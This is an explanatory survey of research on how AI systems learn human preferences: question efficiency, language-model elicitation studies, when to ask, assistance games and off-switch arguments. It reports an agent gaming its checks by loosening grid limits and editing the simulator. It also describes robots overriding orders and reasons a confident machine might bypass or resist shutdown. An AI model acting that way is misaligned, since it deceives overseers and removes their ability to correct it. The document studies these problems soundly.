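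The time people spend is therefore a fairer measure than the number of questions they answer. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares methods by how long people spent giving feedback. After 20 minutes, comparisons had produced much better performance than simple labels, even though a label takes less time to give. Comparisons had no obvious effect on safety, measured by how often the agent strayed onto grass. After 40 minutes, the only method that stood out on safety also asked people to justify their choices. Besides learning which behaviour people prefer, the agent can then learn from their reasons what to avoid in other situations.

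### Differences that change the decision

An assistant that only has to pick the best of 1,000 homes for someone needs just log₂ 1000 ≈ 10 bits of information, rather than all 66, however complicated the person's goal is. Chajewska and colleagues' system needed so few questions about prenatal tests for the same reason. But the person still has to be able to answer the questions, and few people could say whether their favourite home is among the first 500 without looking at the homes.

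Park and Collins's best method needed 413 comparisons when the test included pairs of outcomes that differed by as little as 0.02 in reward, but only about 50 when every pair differed by at least 0.08. The lower figure is the relevant one if mistakes on close calls do little harm.

Asking only about the decision at hand saves less as decisions accumulate. Seven unrelated choices, each among 1,000 options, take about 70 bits to specify, more than the whole goal takes. An assistant that keeps facing new choices therefore does better to learn the goal itself.

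Park and Collins saw a similar effect after 1,000 comparisons. With the full range of settings available, their rule and the information-gain rule led to about equally good choices. When they restricted four of the robot's eight controls in 210 different ways, so that the learner had to find a new best setting each time, their rule did better, having learned more about the user's preferences away from the original best setting.

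### How much information a safe objective needs

An agent that can bring about almost anything has more choices than any assistant today. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences such an agent's objective must contain for the results to be acceptable. They study a designer who gives the agent a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. The agent then learns how the world works and pursues the objective as well as anyone could.

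A result counts as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, a humanoid robot moves its joints at random, falls over and does little harm. At the other, a supremely capable robot pursues a random objective and may rearrange the world into something no one would want. Under this definition, the danger comes from competence, because a clumsy agent with a bad objective achieves very little.

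Their main theorem says that an objective can keep the agent above the threshold only if

information in the objective ≥ D / p

If an objective contains n bits of information about the designer's true preferences, the designer must answer at least n yes/no questions to convey that information.

D is roughly the information needed to pick out an acceptable outcome. Formally, it is the KL divergence between two yes/no events. One has probability v, the safety threshold, and the other has probability u, which is close to the average true value the agent would produce by pursuing a random objective:

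D = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))

If v is 0.5 and u is one in a million, D is about 9 bits.

For each outcome, Marklund and colleagues take the chance that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be. The other quantity, p, is the largest of these averages. If p is also one in a million, the objective needs about 9 million bits. At four seconds per answer, that would take one person more than a year without a break.

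A simplified version of the model shows why the small p increases the number of bits needed so much. Suppose each outcome is randomly assigned one of a million labels, and the agent will be able to reach only the outcomes with one particular label. The designer doesn't know which label that will be, so the objective has to rank an acceptable outcome first among the outcomes with each label, which takes 9 bits per label.

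Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid now looks better by both measures but is at risk of a serious blackout. The designer could forbid these two tricks, but could not list all the others in advance because there are too many.

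They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent, including all its future requests, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and they depend on acceptable outcomes being extraordinarily rare. If one outcome in a million were acceptable, picking one out would take about 20 bits.

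### How regular preferences are

The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Learning that someone dislikes a blackout on Monday would then not help predict how they feel about one on Tuesday.

An objective never needs more information about a goal than the goal contains. In the home example, if twenty levels of importance determine the value of every possible home, 66.4 bits are enough, however many homes there are and however capable the agent is. Under Marklund and colleagues' assumption, by contrast, every additional outcome adds information to the goal, so the designer can never supply all of it.

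They acknowledge this limitation and take a first step beyond it with a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the groups' values are still independent of one another. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. They argue that grouping outcomes may not help much in the grid example, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, an agent that can reach one outcome in a group can reach them all, so the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

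That assumption seems too strong for broad groups. "The grid runs safely" covers a huge number of outcomes that differ in details such as what the logs contain, and the agent needs to reach only one of them. Suppose a group contains ten million outcomes, and the agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach each. It will almost certainly be able to reach at least one, so p is close to 1, and the requirement falls from 9 million bits to about 9.

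Real preferences are certainly more regular than the first theorem assumes, or none of the experiments in this section could have worked. Christiano and colleagues asked about less than 1% of what their agents did, and Asghari and colleagues' model improved on 1,000 requests that it had not trained on. But those systems stayed close to the kinds of behaviour the questions covered. A much more capable agent could bring about situations that no one has experienced or compared, and we have little evidence about how regular people's preferences would be in those situations.

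The designer also doesn't have to supply every bit through questions. Nine million bits is about a megabyte, a tiny fraction of the text a language model learns from, although most of that text isn't about what anyone wants. No source could supply millions of terabytes.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give a similar warning, but they count the states on which an agent and people disagree instead of bits. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches, with four possible states. It values three of them exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. They prove that when people regard no state as perfect, an objective that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic, however many states there are. If people regard 30 out of 100 states as perfect, a catastrophic objective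 has to be wrong about at least 31.

This result also allows the objective to be wrong about any state, whether or not it is right about the others. It shows that catastrophic objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. An agent that had learned people dislike crashes in general would not make the railway mistake.

Limiting the agent also reduces how much information its objective needs. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some objective containing arbitrarily little information can still do better than having no informed agent, provided that the agent pursues it weakly enough and stays close to harmless behaviour. However, a restrained agent also achieves less. The researchers suggest that an agent that keeps learning people's preferences while it acts might avoid this trade-off, but their theorems don't cover that case.

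Regular preferences reduce the number of questions only if the learner has the right list of considerations. Park and Collins found that leaving out an effect the simulated users cared about sharply increased the learner's errors, while including irrelevant effects did only modest harm. In the home example, an unnecessary consideration adds three or four questions. An assistant that has left noise off its list could recommend a flat above a nightclub, however much it learns about the person's views on rent and daylight.

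## Asking in ordinary language, and what people can answer

An assistant built on a language model is unlikely to leave noise off its list, because its training text includes many complaints about noisy flats. The assistant starts with a strong prior about what people want from a home, so nobody has to write the list for it. It can also ask about anything people can put into words.

An assistant that asks in ordinary language can also use answers that no questionnaire would offer. If it asks what matters in a home, someone might reply, "I'm a nurse and I work nights." That person may care about daytime noise, thick curtains, the distance to a hospital and parking at odd hours. A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit of information, while a reply like this can carry many. However, some of those bits reflect only the person's choice of words, and the rest are useful only if the assistant can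 work out what a night nurse probably wants.

Open questions therefore still depend on a behaviour model. In most of the methods described so far, a developer wrote down how likely each answer would be under each goal. With open questions, the behaviour model is implicit in what the language model has learned about how people with different wishes talk, so nobody can easily inspect or correct it.

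### Questions compared with prompts and examples

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether a model's questions convey more than the usual ways of specifying a task. They call the approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and first described it in 2023. Each of 388 people spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences to GPT-4 in one of three tasks:

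- which online articles they would like to read
- when, if ever, it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread
- what a well-formed email address looks like

Some participants wrote a description of their preferences, as they would in a prompt. Others responded to GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes/no questions, or invented examples for them to judge, such as an article on fusion cuisine. In the article task, two more groups judged real articles, which the researchers picked either at random or to cover a wide range of topics.

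Participants then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had told it. General knowledge of people was not enough to make these predictions, because participants often disagreed. The entropy of their answers to a test case averaged 0.77 bits, out of a possible 1.

The main score was how much a method raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to each participant's real judgement, averaged over the five minutes, so methods that learned quickly scored higher. Open questions did significantly better than the alternatives to GATE in the article and email tasks, but only matched written descriptions in the bread task. By the end of the five minutes, the gains over the alternatives were often not statistically significant, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning faster.

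In the email task, written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one that ended in .edu. People who write a rule seem to describe the cases that come to mind, and a model that applies the rule literally will get the other cases wrong.

The writers also overestimated how much their descriptions covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their coverage of article preferences at 5.3 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the loaf of bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Participants generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example.

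A model can also pursue a poor line of questioning. Li and colleagues repeated the article task with Mixtral, an older open model. It performed about as well as GPT-4 overall but tended to stay on the first topic a participant raised. One participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, and the model was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the model asked about articles on how running builds resilience for emergencies.

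### Adding a calculation to the conversation

The researchers told GPT-4 to ask the most informative question, but it did not calculate how informative its questions were. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combined a language model with the calculation of expected information gain.

The system first has GPT-4 list ten features of news articles that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and rank them by importance. The ranking shapes the prior, which allows for wider differences between people on the features GPT-4 ranked as more important. Each question compares two articles with two of the features each, so there are 990 possible comparisons. The system picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 puts it into ordinary words with an example of each article. After the reader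 answers, the system uses Bayes' rule to update the weights of the features.

About 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes, then said which article they preferred in each of 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. The calculated comparisons revealed more about their preferences than comparisons GPT-4 chose on its own. The Bayesian part also predicted people's preferences better than GPT-4 did from the same answers, so GPT-4 did not use all the information in them.

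When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open questions did far better than either kind of comparison, as expected from the bit count. But Handa and colleagues found that their full system, with calculated comparisons and Bayesian predictions, outperformed existing methods that relied on a language model alone. Careful use of the answers seems to have made up for how little information each one carried. The comparisons still covered only ten features, so someone who reads everything about their home town could not convey that interest unless GPT-4 had listed it as a feature.

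### How well models ask

In studies of preferences, it is hard to tell whether a bad prediction comes from a bad question, a bad answer or a bad inference. These causes are easier to separate in games. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, adapted Battleship, in which a player must find ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. At each turn, the player could fire at a square or ask a yes/no question of a partner who could see the whole board, with a limit of 15 questions and 40 shots. The team recorded 126 games played by 42 people, then had three language models play on the same boards.

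GPT-5, the strongest of the three models, matched or exceeded average human performance. Llama 4 Scout already had enough information to answer 18.5% of its questions, and GPT-4o 14.6%, whereas people and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions. The two weaker models also used nearly all the questions they were allowed, while people and GPT-5 asked about eight per game and kept some for later.

The team then had each model propose several questions and used a program to pick the one with the highest expected information gain. A question can yield at most 0.53 bits, assuming that one answer in ten is wrong, and this method raised the average by up to 0.23 bits. It also almost eliminated the redundant questions. But the weaker models' scores rose by less than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards accurate shooting, because the models could not use the extra information to choose better shots.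 When a program also calculated where to fire and when to ask, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, and its win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%.

So a system can ask good questions and still fail to use the answers well. Handa and colleagues saw the same problem when GPT-4 made predictions. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, and the best may no longer need this help. The partners also made mistakes, answering 7.5% of the questions wrongly even though they could see exactly where the ships were.

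Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did this for an assistant that writes instructions for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details of each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, a small open model, then questioned a simulated user that had the full description but was instructed to answer only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

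In simulated tests with one question per hidden detail, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% for the untrained one. Without asking questions, both recovered about 14%, so the training had improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses. The trained assistant was worse at judging when to stop asking, and when it could decide for itself, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

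The team then tested both assistants with 76 people in 456 sessions. Participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image, and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9 and finished a minute and a half sooner. Its questions also increased the image's similarity to the photograph about twice as much as the other assistant's did, by an automatic measure.

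However, the questions were about 20 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so the whole conversation was longer. The trained assistant seemed to ask fewer yes/no questions, so part of its advantage may be that it let people say more in each answer. The participants also had an unusually easy job because they could look at the goal whenever they needed to, while someone who asks for a picture for a birthday card usually has no photograph to consult.

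### When a question is unnecessary

A question is worth asking only if its answer could change what the assistant does. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether language models apply this rule. One of their four settings is a group choosing an apartment. Suppose the assistant does not know whether one member prefers apartment B to apartment C. There are three possibilities:

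- If apartment A is the best choice either way, the assistant should choose A without asking.
- If the best choice depends on the missing preference, the assistant should ask about it.
- If no apartment meets both the budget and the limit on commuting time, no answer about preferences can help. The assistant should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements, such as a slightly longer commute.

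The other settings were allocating objects, scheduling meetings and matching people in pairs. A program could calculate the right response for each of the study's 4,320 tasks. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6% of them. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it already had enough information to act. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them in such tasks. Both models almost always noticed missing information, but they often failed to notice when it made no difference to the right response.

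In a subset of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% when the prompt spelled out what each kind of response had to contain, and to 97.6% when the model also had to give evidence, such as the best choice under each possible preference. Writing down the best apartment for each preference makes it easy to see when the two are the same.

These tasks assume that the assistant's information is correct and that the person can supply whatever is missing. Real requests are often incomplete in ways the person has not noticed.

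### Requests based on false beliefs about the machine

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Goal Alignment* that people leave things out of a request largely because of what they believe about the machine. Someone who expects a robot to do a task in a certain way will mention only the details that this way doesn't already settle. If the robot works differently, the request no longer specifies everything the person wants.

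In their example, a user asks a robot for a cup of tea. The quickest way is to use the nearest tea leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wants good tea but doesn't say so. The robot can learn more if the user also describes how to do the job. The user's plan is to fetch a ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. But the user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

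The robot cannot follow the plan, but it can work out what the user expects the result to be. To do this, it simulates the plan using the user's beliefs about the robot instead of the facts. The imagined result includes tea, good leaves, a ladder next to the cupboard and a robot that has climbed it. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the true goal contains everything in the request and nothing outside the imagined result:

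request ⊆ goal ⊆ imagined result

The robot still has to find out which parts of the imagined result the user cares about. It should name a condition and ask whether the user would mind if it did not hold, as in "Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" Asking "Are you sure you only need tea?" would not help. The user would say yes, because the missing conditions, such as making the tea with water, are ones they can't imagine the robot breaking.

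### Choosing which conditions to ask about

The robot first checks whether it can bring about the whole imagined result in its own way. If it can, it does so without asking anything, since the true goal must then be satisfied. Otherwise it estimates how likely each condition is to be part of the goal. The estimate uses a formula like the Boltzmann model:

weight = exp(−β × |length of the user's plan − length of the shortest plan that achieves the request and the condition|)

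The shortest plan here is the shortest one that would work if the user's beliefs about the robot were true. A condition gets a high weight if wanting it would explain why the user's plan is as long as it is. The user's plan for the tea has five steps. Suppose the user believes that a robot could make tea from the nearest leaves in two. With β = 1, the weights are:

| Condition | Shortest plan that includes it | Weight |
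|---|---|---|
| The tea is made from good leaves | 5 steps | 1 |
| The robot has climbed the ladder | 5 steps | 1 |
| The ladder is next to the cupboard | 4 steps | 0.37 |
| The tea contains water | 2 steps | 0.05 |

The first two conditions explain the plan equally well, so we cannot tell from the plan alone whether the user wants good tea or enjoys seeing robots on ladders. Asking the user one question can resolve this ambiguity, which also arises in inverse reinforcement learning.

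The last row shows a weakness of the formula: water gets the lowest weight because every plan the user can imagine includes it, even though the user would insist on it. This does no harm because the algorithm never drops a condition just for having a low weight. After each "no", the robot looks for a plan that satisfies everything the user has confirmed and everything it has not yet asked about. If it finds one, it stops asking and carries out that plan. After each "yes", it checks whether the confirmed conditions can all be achieved together, and if not, it reports that it can't do the job.

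In the tea example, climbing the ladder is the only condition the robot can't meet. Once the user says this doesn't matter, the robot can meet all the others, including the one about the water, without asking about them. Over ten runs, it asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than eight.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. They removed one condition from each goal to create an incomplete request, and they gave the simulated user false beliefs by deleting some requirements and side effects of the robot's actions. The last column of the table gives the number of questions the robot would need if it asked about every condition.

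| Type of problem | Solved without a question | Average questions in the other problems | Conditions in those problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0 of 5 | 2.6 to 7.3 | 3 to 8 |
| Delivering packages by truck | 4 of 5 | 14.1 | 23 |
| Running elevators | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14.0 | 24 and 25 |
| Delivering packages by truck and plane | 2 of 5 | 9.8 to 10.8 | 12 |
| Directing planetary rovers | 4 of 5 | 29.3 | 55 |

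In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot did not have to ask anything, because it could produce the whole imagined result in another way. In the hardest problem, it asked 29.3 questions on average. Only one of the 55 conditions was missing from the request, so a robot that knew this and could ask about groups of conditions would need no more than six questions. But if asked about 27 conditions at once, few people could say whether they would mind a change to any of them.

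The algorithm must be given the user's exact beliefs about the robot, information no real robot has. A program given the true goal also answered every question correctly. The results show how many questions the method needs under ideal conditions, but not whether people can answer them.

### Language models and hidden goals

In November 2026, Sikes and Sreedharan tested language models on a version of this problem in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*. They built 500 planning problems in which a user had two to six goals and the robot knew only some of them. Each model received the user's plan and descriptions of the real situation and of what the user believed, and had to name all the user's goals.

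None of the four models tested asked a question of its own accord. All four were fairly small open models, and the prompts requested an immediate answer. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, where the prompt offered asking as an option, much stronger models intervened too often. Whether a model asks may therefore depend as much on its instructions as on its ability.

The researchers next told the models to ask questions, gave them the answers, and had them name the goals again. The table shows how often two of the models named every goal without adding false ones, with the final request worded the same way.

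| Type of problem | Gemma 4, before and after asking | Qwen 3.5, before and after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% → 42% | 19% → 27% |
| Preparing children's snacks | 20% → 18% | 24% → 13% |
| Delivering packages by truck | 31% → 32% | 39% → 31% |
| Directing planetary rovers | 22% → 21% | 52% → 37% |
| Directing satellites | 4% → 8% | 12% → 11% |

Asking was a clear help with the blocks, but elsewhere it made little difference or did harm. One reason is that the models added false goals more often after receiving answers. Qwen did so in 36% of its final answers, compared with 11% before.

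Another reason may be the quality of the answers, which came from a third language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, that played the user. Some answers listed all the goals, which left nothing to infer. Others contained false information, such as that the robot's incomplete list covered every goal. Li, Tamkin and colleagues had found that language models playing people gave results similar to those of real participants in the article and email tasks, but not in the bread task.

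A more basic problem is that this simulated user had the complete list of the user's goals. According to Mechergui and Sreedharan, real users can't produce such a list. The experiment therefore leaves out the difficulty that makes hidden goals hard to elicit.

### Preferences that form while people answer

All these methods assume that the person has a goal, even if they can't state all of it. Psychologists have found cases where people seem to have no settled preference to report.

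Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They had 173 students choose between two bets that were worth about the same on average. One offered a high chance of a small win, and the other a low chance of a large win. For example, the first might give a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95.

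Later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. In 1973, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same reversal among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

Random mistakes would produce reversals in both directions, but the opposite reversal was much rarer. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that people often work out a preference only when asked, and that the form of the question affects the result. Naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing between bets draws attention to the chance of winning.

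An assistant that learned only from these people's choices would conclude that they like safe bets, the opposite of what it would conclude from their prices alone. If it used both and assigned each bet a single value, the answers would conflict. It might then infer that people are almost indifferent or that they answer carelessly, although their answers to each kind of question are quite regular.

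The calculation of information gain assumes that the person's goal exists before the question. If the person forms a preference while answering, the learner's uncertainty falls just as it would if the preference had already been there. The fall in uncertainty is therefore no evidence that the person had a goal beforehand.

The assistant could check an answer by asking about the same thing in more than one form. The night nurse will probably favour a quiet bedroom both when choosing between two flats and when asked how much extra rent quiet is worth, and the assistant can then rely on the answer. If the answers conflict, the assistant could point this out and let the person think it over. It would then be helping to form a preference as well as measuring one, and whoever designs its questions would have some influence over what people end up wanting.

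Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for such an influence in their data by comparing the test judgements of people who had answered GPT-4's questions with those of people who had only written a description. They found no shift. This result is reassuring but limited, because the comparison used the share of each group that said yes to each test case. If the questions had pushed some people towards yes and others towards no, the changes would have cancelled out. Writing a description may also have shaped the other group's preferences.

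The bets in the 1971 experiment were worth almost the same, so a student lost little by getting the worse one. People's answers probably depend less on the form of the question when one option is much better for them. But some important decisions involve options the person has never experienced, such as living in another country. The person may still have to work out what they want, so an assistant that asks twice in the same week could get two different answers without either being a mistake.

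## Acting before the goal is fully known

An assistant can often help when it knows only part of a goal. If someone doesn't yet know what they want from a move abroad, it can still look up visa rules. So the main reply to both earlier problems, wrong behaviour models and the number of questions, is that a system can act before it has learned everything. It keeps several candidate goals open, avoids actions that would be terrible under any likely one, and asks when the answer matters. Marklund and colleagues had such an agent in mind when they suggested learning preferences while acting.

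Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* made this idea widely known. A reader's summary, *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, lists his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expressed the idea as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. It adds a second player and a hidden goal to a Markov decision process. At the start, chance draws a goal θ from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees the result. At each step both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward:

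R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, and a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions. Because the robot and the person share the same reward, the robot benefits from learning θ and the person benefits from teaching it to the robot. Nobody has to add a separate reward for asking or explaining.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in the obvious alternative, which is to infer a reward function by IRL and then optimise it. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that adopts the reward function of a person who wants coffee will want coffee itself, when it should want the person to have some. The second is that IRL assumes the person acts as if alone. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. In an assistance game, the person can stop to show these things, and the robot can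 ask what a button does or try making a cup and accept correction.

The robot needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ, but finding the best strategies is still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to reduce the calculation exponentially by using the fact that the person has full information.

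The model also leaves out part of the problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an efficient solution might have the person transmit θ to the robot, after which both could use ordinary reinforcement learning. This assumes they already have a code for transmitting goals, and finding one is a large part of the difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow the strategy the calculation assigns.

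### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an assistant has a plan that is worth 10 if the user wants it and −50 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0, and a question costs 1 in time and annoyance. If p is the probability that the user wants the plan, then

value of acting = 10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

value of asking = 10p − 1

The second line assumes a correct answer, so the assistant carries out the plan only if the user wants it.

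| Probability that the user wants the plan | Act | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −47 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −20 | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 98% | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 8.9 | 0 |

The assistant should ask when it is between 10% and 98% sure that the user wants the plan carried out. Below that range it should drop the plan without asking, and above it, it should act. If p is the probability that the user wants the plan, a question prevents a loss of 50 with probability 1 − p, so asking is better than acting as long as 50(1 − p) is more than 1, the loss from asking. If the possible loss were only 5, the assistant could act at 80%. An assistant should therefore check before it deletes the files on a desktop, but not before it opens a file.

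Unreliable answers make asking less attractive. If one answer in ten is wrong, a single question is worth asking only when p is between about 43% and 96%.

An assistant also has less need to ask when its mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the user can undo an unwanted plan at a total loss of 2. Acting is then worth 10p − 2(1 − p), which beats asking whenever p is above 50%. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into an assistant based on a language model. The model generates several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers and corrections, and asks only if asking has a higher expected net value than acting.

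In a test on household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of simulated users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. A separate test used ambiguous questions and let users correct an answer afterwards. In that test, the assistant often inferred that asking first would gain nothing. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked less as their reasoning effort increased.

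### Confidence from a wrong model

The 98% threshold means odds of 49 to 1. At the two doors, the learner that assumed full foresight exceeded those odds after one choice, so under this rule it would never ask about the prize.

The rule works only if the learner's probabilities are about right. Suppose a learner gives each of several plans a 99% chance of being what the user wants, but users want only 80% of them. Acting without asking then yields an average of −2 per plan instead of the predicted 9.4, while asking first would have yielded 7. By not asking, the learner also misses answers that could have exposed its mistake.

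In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this problem with orders instead of questions. In their simulations, a person orders one of ten actions at each step and sometimes makes random mistakes. The robot infers from the orders how much the person cares about each feature of an action, and may override an order. They proved that if the robot's model is right and the person is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on its best inference does better on average than one that always obeys. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

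The advantage can disappear when the model is wrong, depending on the type of error:

- A robot that is missing features the person cares about obeys too little, and can do worse than one that always obeys.
- A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeys more than it would with the right list, and still does better than one that always obeys.
- A wrong estimate of how often the person makes mistakes has no effect if the robot acts on the single set of weights that best fits the orders. It can change the actions of a robot that uses the posterior average.

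To see why missing features are dangerous, suppose a user wants to travel with a friend and orders the friend's flight, which is slower and more expensive than another. A robot that considers only price and journey time, and assumes that less of each is better, can't find any weights that make this flight the better choice, so it treats the order as a mistake and books the other one.

Milli and colleagues turned this into a check for wrong models. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and counts how many it would have followed if each had been the first order it received. A robot with the right features should nearly always follow a first order. If it often would not, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. This check improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. But it can't detect every wrong model. Choosing door A makes sense for someone who thinks the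 prize is worthless, so short-sighted orders would pass the check. Milli and colleagues recommend that, for now, designers make robots err on the side of obedience.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

An extreme order is to switch the machine off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to stop it. Waiting has the same effect as asking the person about the plan, with no loss from asking. With the numbers above, waiting is worth 10p, which is 50(1 − p) more than acting, so a robot that is uncertain about the plan has a reason to let the person switch it off.

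That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain, and people's mistakes can outweigh it. If the person wrongly stops one good plan in a hundred, waiting is worth 9.9p, so a robot that is more than 99.8% sure its plan is good does better by bypassing the switch.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a deeper objection to the argument that a machine should accept shutdown because people know something about its goal that it does not. The machine would do better to keep running, learn what they know by observing them, and then pursue the goal itself.

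Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that has learned people's preferences badly. Its goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but it doesn't know the colour. People argue that it should let them switch it off because they do know. Instead, it asks them, learns that the colour is red, and makes red paperclips, so its uncertainty let people influence the colour but not whether it made paperclips.

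The essay also reports an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection. One of the essay's criticisms was that assistance games only move the problem up a level, because someone still has to write the right rule for inferring preferences. Russell replied that this understates the advance. He compared it to writing a correct square-root algorithm, which also moves the problem up a level but is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences inferred with it. But he argued that if the rule leads the machine to the wrong goal, the machine will pursue that goal and still have no reason to accept shutdown.

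Russell also maintained that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original argument. He stressed that it begins with a weak prior and converges only gradually. This is a good answer if the prior includes the true goal and the behaviour model is accurate. In that case, a person reaching for the switch is strong evidence against the current plan, and by the time the machine stops deferring, its estimate of what people want is accurate.

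However, a machine with a wrong model of human behaviour can converge on the wrong goal, and it may then stop deferring to people. The objection therefore seems right about shutdown. Uncertainty makes a machine cautious while it is learning, but a developer who wants the off switch to work after a modelling error needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on what the machine believes about people's goals.

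### Demonstrations meant as lessons

A person who knows that a robot is learning may act differently in order to teach it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot assigns equal probability to every θ from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1 in total, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

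In simulations with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed for teaching than from demonstrations that only maximized reward. A demonstrator who only maximized reward went straight to the best spot on a map and stayed there, while one who was teaching also visited the second-best spot.

The robot can learn even more if it knows that the person is teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a person walking along a pavement beside some grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who isn't teaching is equally likely to walk on either, but someone who is teaching would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that starts with even odds that the grass is allowed and sees the person stay on the pavement should lower that probability to one third if it assumes the person isn't teaching, and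 to zero if it assumes they are.

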